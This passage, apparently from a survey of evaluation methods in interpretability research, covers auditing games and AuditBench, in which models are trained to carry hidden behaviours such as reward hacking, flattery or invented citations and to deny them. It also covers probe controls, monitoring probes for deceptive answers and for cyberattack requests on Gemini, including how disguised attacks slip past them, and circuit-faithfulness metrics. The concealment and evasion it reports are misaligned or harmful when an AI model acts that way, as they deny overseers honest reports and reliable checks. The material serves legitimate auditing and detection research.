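In his view, a strong baseline in such cases shows that the task was easier than it looked, which makes the SAE's success less impressive. It also suggests that fewer tasks need interpretability than researchers had thought. He counts a linear probe used only as a classifier as a method without interpretability, so when one outperforms an SAE, the result matters for the whole field of interpretability and not just for SAEs.

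### Finding a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is, so their findings can be checked against a known answer. Anthropic ran a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its training scored it. The developers had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective.

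To succeed in an auditing game, investigators have to pick out the relevant evidence, form a hypothesis and be right about a fact that someone else can check. An SAE can get a good proxy score, with accurate explanations for thousands of latents, without anyone learning anything important about the model. But success in the game reflects the whole investigation, not any one method. Marks, who worked on the game, later listed it among the cases with a surprisingly good baseline, because semantic search (finding texts by meaning) also worked well. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than his team had realised.

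Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team cannot repeat an audit once it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour using either demonstrations of it or fictional documents describing it. They then trained each version not to admit to its behaviour, using either supervised finetuning on good answers or KTO, which also penalises admissions. This gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

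The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 16 runs per target.

Some of the tools were black-box, meaning they used only the target model's inputs and outputs. With prefilling, for example, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. Three of the black-box tools also came in a "scaffolded" form, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. The white-box tools used the target's internals and included SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which reads token predictions from an intermediate layer) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe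 activations in words).

| Extra tool | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools raised the success rate on some target models and lowered it on others, and these differences almost exactly cancel over all 56 models. On models trained on documents and then finetuned not to confess, the tools' average success rate was 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On the corresponding models trained on demonstrations, the two were about equal. On the models trained with KTO, the white-box average was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below chat alone.

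That average slightly understates how well the white-box tools did, because it includes honesty steering, which made targets admit to faults they did not have and so misled the agent. The other four white-box tools average about 3 points above chat alone. The best of them were activation oracles and steering derived from prompts that elicit confessions. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target.

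The comparison does not isolate the value of access to a model's internals. Without scaffolding, the black-box tools did no better than chat, so their large gains came from the second model that wrote the prompts. In two-thirds of runs, agents offered plain text completion never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered the output of the SAE and activation oracle tools in several stages, but no second model used those tools to run many varied experiments. A white-box tool with similar scaffolding might do much better. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the choice of scaffolding matters as much as the underlying technique.

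AuditBench also found that a tool can provide the right evidence and still fail to help. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The SAE tool found latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a useful clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A score based only on the tool's output would have counted this as a success, whereas AuditBench counts it as a failure. A developer needs both scores to know whether to improve the SAE or the investigator.

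In the most favourable case for SAEs, the target was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The chat-only agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with the SAE did so in 8. Latents about regulation and criticism of government led the SAE agent to ask about AI policy. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion succeeded in 15 each. The target was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so the result may be worse on a new model.

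None of the 13 configurations was a null baseline, such as an SAE with shuffled explanations. That baseline would show whether the agent benefits from accurate information about the target or just from a list of topics it had not thought of. The success rate also does not penalize wrong guesses, since one correct guess in ten is enough. An auditor of a real model would not know which of the ten guesses to believe, or whether the model had a hidden behaviour at all.

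Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find with white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow finetuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while a behaviour that emerged during ordinary training could be more diffuse. Other studies they cite offer more support for using access to internals. In one game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In another study, an agent that compared activations before and after finetuning inferred the subject of the finetuning more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. That method requires a copy of the model before finetuning, which an outside auditor may not have.

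## Probe experiments: control tasks, text baselines and operating thresholds

Several of the comparisons above used ordinary probes as the baseline. Probes also need controls, because a probe is a trained classifier and can learn part of the task itself. If an activation identifies the word it came from, a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "quickly" an adverb. It will then tag parts of speech accurately even if the model does not represent them.

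### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task uses the same texts and the same set of labels as the real task but gives every word a random label. For part-of-speech tagging, each word in the vocabulary draws one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be a verb in every sentence. The model can't have learned these assignments. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

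$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

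The three probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the large network also learns almost all of the random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably make the neural networks more selective.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe on both the real task and the control task.

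Accuracy on a control task may therefore depend on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags. Selectivity would rank that probe as the least selective in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the activations lack a property. Barez and colleagues treat it as leaving the question open, but they take high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That goes too far, because a probe that memorises random labels poorly can still succeed by detecting a correlate of the real labels.

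### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and an activation $R$, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

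$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the cross-entropy loss of a probe $q$. No probe's loss can be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so a probe can only underestimate the information the activation carries about the label, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. On this view, weakening a probe to make it more selective only makes the estimate worse.

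Under the same framework, if a model gives different activations to different sentences, the activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences do, because each sentence could in principle be recovered from its activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well English sentences determine their part-of-speech tags, which is a fact about English. It would find just as much information in a network with random weights, provided that network also gave different sentences different activations.

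A model can change how easily a classifier extracts the information. Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but do not offer one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that follow a simple pattern in the activations take fewer bits to convey. The paper argues that this measure does not need the careful tuning that selectivity does.

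Pimentel and colleagues also replace the random task with a poorer input. Their control function $c$ discards the context and keeps only the identity of the word, and the gain is the information that this loses:

$$\text{gain} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

Unlike selectivity, which compares a probe's results on two tasks, gain compares two inputs on the same task. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" estimated gain by comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT reduced uncertainty more than fastText in only 5 of the 11 languages tested. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it did so in all 11, with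 a gain of at most 12%.

The true gain cannot be negative, so the six negative estimates must come from imperfect probes. This makes the theorem about perfect probes less useful in practice. A real probe is trained on limited data, and its score reflects both what information is present and what is easy to learn, so the choice of comparison matters more.

### One probe, several margins

The ten-emotion probe from *From Encoding to Generation*, mentioned at the start, shows how much that choice matters. It used layer 11 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to classify short descriptions of situations, and scored 63.6%:

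| Baseline | Accuracy | Margin of the layer-11 probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% | 53.6 points |
| Same probe, shuffled labels | 10.6% | 53.0 points |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5% | 9.1 points |
| Word counts | 54.6% | 9.0 points |

The shuffled-label baseline adds almost no information beyond the chance baseline here. Each text gets a random label, so memorising the training texts doesn't help a probe on new ones, and even the most powerful probe should score about 10%. Hewitt and Liang's control is stricter because each word keeps its random tag in the test set, so a probe can score above chance by memorising the tags. Shuffling the labels of whole texts mainly checks for mistakes such as test data leaking into training.

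The two text baselines are more informative. A classifier on word counts achieves 83% of the probe's improvement over chance, even though it must learn from 3,200 training texts that "scared" and "frightened" are related, while Llama learned this from far more text. A probe on the token embeddings mostly avoids this disadvantage, because the embeddings already contain what Llama learned about individual words. It does no better than word counts, so the remaining 9 points probably come from how the later layers combine words.

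The 9-point gap is several times the sampling error on 800 test texts, but it averages over easy and hard distinctions. When the researchers trained separate classifiers for pairs of emotions, the probe scored 10.5 points higher than word counts on "furious" against "grateful" and 1.1 points lower on "afraid" against "terrified". The overall gap therefore doesn't support a claim that Llama represents small differences in fear.

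### Controls for a specific shortcut

Probes can also use shortcuts other than words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the activation at each token of the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and patched it into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted these labels on unseen questions with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B over 25 tasks.

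The answer is recovered more often at earlier tokens, so a probe could score well by detecting a token's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to test this. For the first, they gave all activations at the same position one random label, adapting Hewitt and Liang's control by using positions instead of words. These probes scored 0.615, so the activations contain some information about position. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. This keeps the success rate at each position but removes any other relation between activations and labels, so the control's score of 0.552 estimates how much position could contribute to the real result. The real probe scored 0.836, and position could account for only a small part of that.

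The control does not account for differences between questions. If some questions are easy, most activations from their reasoning may recover the answer, and a probe could score well by recognising easy questions. Shuffling across questions destroys this cue too, so the cue may account for part of the 0.284 selectivity. Comparing recovering and failed activations within a single question would remove this cue.

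The paper also reports that selectivity against the position shuffle was positive for all 50 probes, but this does not establish that every probe worked. On a causal judgement task, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042, so its control must have scored 0.482. About two-fifths of that selectivity comes from the control scoring below chance (0.5).

A control can also be too weak. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to use probes to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions in training. The probe has to separate the suspect questions from questions the model has not seen, but it can exploit any difference in topic or style. Braun therefore subtracted the accuracy of a classifier that sees only surface features of the text:

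$$\Delta_\ell = \text{accuracy of probe at layer } \ell - \text{accuracy of surface classifier}$$

He tested this on simulated activations with no contamination, where a test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time:

| Features in the surface classifier | Its accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 99% |

The larger control was a weaker test because the classifier had only a few hundred questions to learn from, and the extra features made it perform worse. This made the probe appear to detect information that was missing from the text. Word-count classifiers, which have one feature per word, carry the same risk on small datasets. Researchers should tune the baseline as carefully as the probe and check whether the baseline's accuracy is still rising with more data.

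Braun's revised method measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, which cancels the surface classifier's score. It also subtracts the pattern found between two groups of unseen questions. On real models, this correction was very noisy. Accounting for its uncertainty raised one result's p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun reports detecting no contamination in any of his tests, even on models that their developers had deliberately contaminated.

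### Decodable and used

A probe can beat all these baselines without reading anything the model uses. The usual follow-up is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the model gets worse. If $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Researchers have deleted a probe's direction from a model's activations and taken a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion leaves the information in place. In the paper's example, an activation stores the same bit twice, $h = (y, y)$. If a probe reads the first copy, deleting its direction gives $(0, y)$. The original probe then fails, but a newly trained one can read the second copy. Whether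 the model's performance drops depends only on which copy the model uses.

Jiang checked this on small models trained to track a running state, such as whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. After he deleted the probe's direction, a new probe was as accurate as the original in nearly every case. For one model, accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after.

He then deleted directions repeatedly, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or he had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions. Because removing that many directions could damage a model regardless of what they contained, he also tested removing the same number of random directions. On two of his three tasks, deleting one direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, which wrongly suggested that they didn't need the information. Deleting the whole set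 reduced accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while deleting random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

On the third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, removing 100 random directions reduced one transformer's accuracy above chance by 59%. Jiang therefore compared the effects of removing 32 directions. In the same transformer, removing the probe's directions reduced accuracy above chance by 83%, while removing random ones reduced it by 4%.

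This is better evidence of use, but it has limits that Jiang acknowledges. A large drop shows that the model needs the deleted directions, but not that it does the computation there. Many of the deletions also stopped before probes had fallen to chance. In one training run, a linear probe did fall to about chance (51.4%) after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form that linear probes miss. Each model also learned only one task. In a general-purpose language model, the same directions might carry other information that the task needs.

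Mehrafarin and Konstas tested the reverse claim, that adding the right information improves the answer. For each question, they turned the model's last activation before answering towards that question's recovering activations and away from its failed ones. Llama's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 46% to 85%. But they had identified the recovering activations by checking them against the correct answer, so each direction may contain the answer to its question. When they averaged the directions over a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even though the probes had found a difference between the two classes that held across questions.

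### From a score to an alarm

Someone who only wants to detect harmful prompts may not care whether the model uses the information the probe detects, but they have to choose an operating threshold, the cutoff on the probe's output at which it raises an alarm. This threshold applies to each input, unlike a pass threshold, which applies to the probe's benchmark score. AUROC summarizes performance across all operating thresholds, so a probe can pass on AUROC even if no single threshold works in practice.

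Take two invented probes for deceptive answers, both with an AUROC of 0.95. Probe A's outputs for honest and deceptive answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Probe B ranks 90% of deceptive answers above every honest one and can't distinguish the other 10% from honest answers. Recall, the share of deceptive answers caught, depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts:

| Probe | AUROC | Recall with 1% false alarms | Recall with 0.1% false alarms |
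|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| B | 0.95 | 90% | 90% |

Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a million answers produce almost 10,000 false alarms, and only 8% of probe B's alarms are correct. The rate also holds only for the kind of data on which the operator measured it. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on everyday conversation could give far more on fiction, where characters lie.

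*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind set the threshold for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation data, rather than fixing the false-alarm rate. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The ratio of 50 to 5 would suit a service where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and missing an attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

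They used the same weights to compare methods on new kinds of data. The published errors match this formula, in which each term is an average over the relevant test sets:

$$\text{error} = \frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,F_{\text{security}} + 5\,M}{57}$$

Here $F$ is a false-alarm rate and $M$ is the share of attacks missed. A rule that never raises an alarm has $F = 0$ and $M = 100\%$, so its error is 8.8%. The paper does not list this baseline, but it changes how the results read:

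| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
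| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Never raises an alarm | 0% | 100% | 100% | 8.8% |
| A probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.14% |

An error of 6.18% is less impressive when compared with the 8.8% error from doing nothing. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, misses seven-eighths of the attacks hidden in long prompts but has a lower weighted error than Flash Lite. A single figure is useful for setting a threshold, but users also need the individual rates it combines.

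The long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, while the probes in the table had trained only on shorter ones. Averaging the scores over so many tokens drowns out a short malicious request. Taking the highest score has the opposite problem. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of $n$ tokens then raises a false alarm with probability

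$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

This is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000, so a threshold that suits short prompts can fail on long ones. As a compromise, the selected probe averages scores within ten-token windows and takes the highest average. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with an error of 2.38%, but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

One variant of Kramár and colleagues' probe had an error of 2.50%, which beat Flash Lite but not Flash or Pro, although they write that it outperforms all the language models. They also claim, more fairly, that the probes perform comparably to the larger models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because the team tuned their thresholds for this weighting, while the language models only answered yes or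 no. The selected probe also missed 42% of disguised attacks written by another model, while Flash missed 21%.

A cascade combines the two kinds of classifier by giving the probe two operating thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With Flash handling about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone, and a cheaper version beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and often overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The team's findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. However, no classifier they tested came close to stopping every attack without also flagging many harmless prompts.

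## Circuit experiments: faithfulness cutoffs, statistical tests and the MIB benchmark

Deleting a probe's directions can show that a model needs some information, but not which components use it. Researchers who propose a circuit make the stronger claim that certain components and connections carry out a task and that the network could perform it without the rest. They test this claim with a faithfulness score, which depends on how they ablate the rest of the network, how large a circuit they allow and what they compare the circuit with.

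### Indirect object identification

The best-studied circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. This task, indirect object identification (IOI), is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it with the same 2019 model.

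Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences.

Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect that the second "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are missing. Ablating all the regular name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

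To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names. Such sentences have no right answer, so the averages keep the grammar but not the information about which name is repeated. Let $F(C)$ be the circuit's average logit difference and $F(M)$ the full model's. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement |
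|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every part $K$ of the circuit |
| Minimality | For every component $v$, there is a $K$ for which $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ is large |

In the two-node network from the theory section, the circuit with only node A is faithful but incomplete, because when A is removed, the full network still works through B and the circuit does not. The minimality criterion also allows for backups like B. In the circuit with both nodes, A counts as necessary because removing it destroys the output once B has been removed.

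The IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. Completeness was harder to check because the circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search for the largest mismatch. The mismatches were small for the random subsets and the groups, but the greedy search found some as large as 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the hardest test of completeness. All its components passed the minimality test, though the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the full model's.

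Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads. It was more faithful than the circuit they proposed, with a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, but removing random subsets or groups of heads showed that it was incomplete. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would have chosen this circuit, even though it omits heads that can take over when others are removed.

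The 87% measures the 26 heads together with all the MLPs (the layers between the attention layers), not the 26 heads alone. The researchers never ablated the MLPs when they tested the circuit, and they found that the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

Wang and colleagues used their account to make a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. An extra sentence about Mary made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra sentence about John lowered the error rate to 0.4%. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting duplicates, but not the exact list of heads. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

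### Circuit size and ablation method

Wang and colleagues chose their heads by hand. Automated methods estimate how much each edge (a connection between two components) matters and keep those that score above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff makes the circuit larger, until it includes the entire model, which is perfectly faithful but explains nothing.

A faithfulness target likewise determines the circuit's size. Suppose a method's best circuits reach 78% faithfulness with 1% of the model's edges, 88% with 3% and 93% with 10%. Using the same model and method, a researcher who requires 75% would publish the smallest circuit, and one who requires 90% would publish one ten times as large.

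The score also depends on how the researcher ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure on the IOI circuit:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
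| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, including those the circuit uses | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences that name the subject first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0% and others gave scores above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. The IOI circuit specifies edges and token positions, so the procedure that fits it best ablates all other edges and positions. The circuit's median score under that procedure was well above 100%.

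The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after dividing, which can change the result substantially. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The example also shows that a good average can hide large errors in opposite directions. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's scores varied widely between sentences, so it matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

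Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer with a known program to show that the problem goes beyond measurement error. The model computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. Replacing its activations with those from another such input changes nothing, so a researcher using that ablation would leave the edge out of the circuit, while one using zeros would include it because zeros destroy the position information. An earlier evaluation had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct when testing methods that use activations from other inputs, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to run the methods, three discovery methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

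The choice of ablation therefore partly determines which question the experiment answers. With zero ablation, the IOI circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name. If activations are instead replaced with their averages over similar sentences, the model already predicts a name, and the circuit only has to determine which one. A published score is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which question they were testing.

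### Tests against random circuits

Even with a fixed procedure, 87% needs a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed five statistical tests. Three compare a circuit with an ideal, and two compare it with random circuits:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result that favours the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often | The null survives |
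| Independence | With the circuit removed, the rest performs independently of the full model | The null survives |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges | The null survives for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Rejection |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Rejection |

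For minimality, the researchers needed examples of irrelevant edges. They added a random path to the circuit, assumed the path was useless, and measured the effect of removing one of its edges. They repeated this 10,000 times for the larger circuits. For sufficiency, they built 100 random circuits by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit reached a chosen size. At the 5% significance level, a candidate circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100.

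The tests covered two circuits built into small transformers and four that other researchers had found in trained models. One of these four is the IOI circuit. The others complete repeated sequences (induction), choose a later year to end a date range (greater-than), and predict variable names in the documentation of Python functions (docstring).

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
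|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The built-in circuits are known to be correct, so their passes show that the tests are not impossibly strict. But the null hypothesis in the ideal tests is that the circuit is good, so a small dataset makes them easier to pass. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests pass a bad circuit.

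The equivalence test also ignores how much the circuit and the model differ. A circuit fails if its logit difference is 1% too low on every sentence, but passes if it doubles the logit difference on half the sentences and reduces it to zero on the other half. The test result therefore doesn't establish whether a circuit is a good approximation.

IOI did better in the comparison with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges. Both are small circuits from toy transformers, so a fairly large random circuit has a good chance of containing all of their edges. How hard a random baseline is to beat therefore depends on the model as well as on the size of the random circuits.

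The IOI circuit failed all the ideal tests but easily beat chance. These results strongly support the claim that its heads matter more than random ones, but not the claim that they are the whole mechanism with nothing superfluous. The researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

In the partial necessity test, removing each of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model. For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did even more damage than removing the entire model, but only when the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, not with zeros. They conclude that the damage done by removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

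### MIB's circuit track

By 2025, researchers had many methods for finding circuits but no common test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues built one in *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Both use four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset.

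MIB's main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It mostly tests models on tasks they perform with at least 75% accuracy, since a circuit for a task the model can't do would mean little. A fifth model, from the InterpBench collection, has a known circuit that its developers trained into it.

MIB defines faithfulness with a floor as well as a ceiling:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

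Here $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Each input is paired with a fixed counterfactual, a similar prompt with a different answer, and $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two answers. Ablated components take the values they have on the counterfactual, so the empty circuit gives the same output as the full network does on that prompt. A score of 0 therefore means that the circuit favors the counterfactual answer as strongly as the full network does on the counterfactual. If the network favors each prompt's own answer by the same margin, a circuit that gives the two answers equal logits scores 0.5.

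To avoid choosing one cutoff, MIB scores each discovery method at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. (Including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges, which makes circuits of components comparable with circuits of edges.) With $k$ as the size, two areas summarise the curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \int f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

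The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task strongly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the model's, including when the model does badly, so its ideal value is 0. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at every size and another's have 1.5, their CPRs are 0.5 and 1.5, but both methods have a CMD of 0.5. CPR suits a researcher who wants to know which components help with the task. CMD is better for explaining what the model does, because it counts deviations above and below the model's performance equally.

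Integrating over circuit sizes removes the need for a single cutoff but gives most of the weight to large circuits. Suppose one method's circuits jump from a faithfulness of 0 to perfect faithfulness at 1% of the edges, and another's do so at 10%. Their CMDs are 0.01 and 0.10. The difference is small compared with the score of around 0.7 for random circuits, but the second method needs a circuit ten times as large. The faithfulness curve is therefore useful alongside the area for anyone who wants a circuit small enough to understand.

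Users upload their circuits to MIB, which also scores them on a private test set. For IOI, this set contains new names and objects. Keeping the set private stops users from tuning a method to the test examples, but it does not protect against a flaw in the metric.

### Results from the shared task

The first community-wide comparison on MIB was a competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results for eight new circuit methods from three teams. The table shows some of them next to MIB's own baselines:

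| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 | CMD, multiple choice in Qwen | CPR, IOI in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | not reported |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.20 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.85 |
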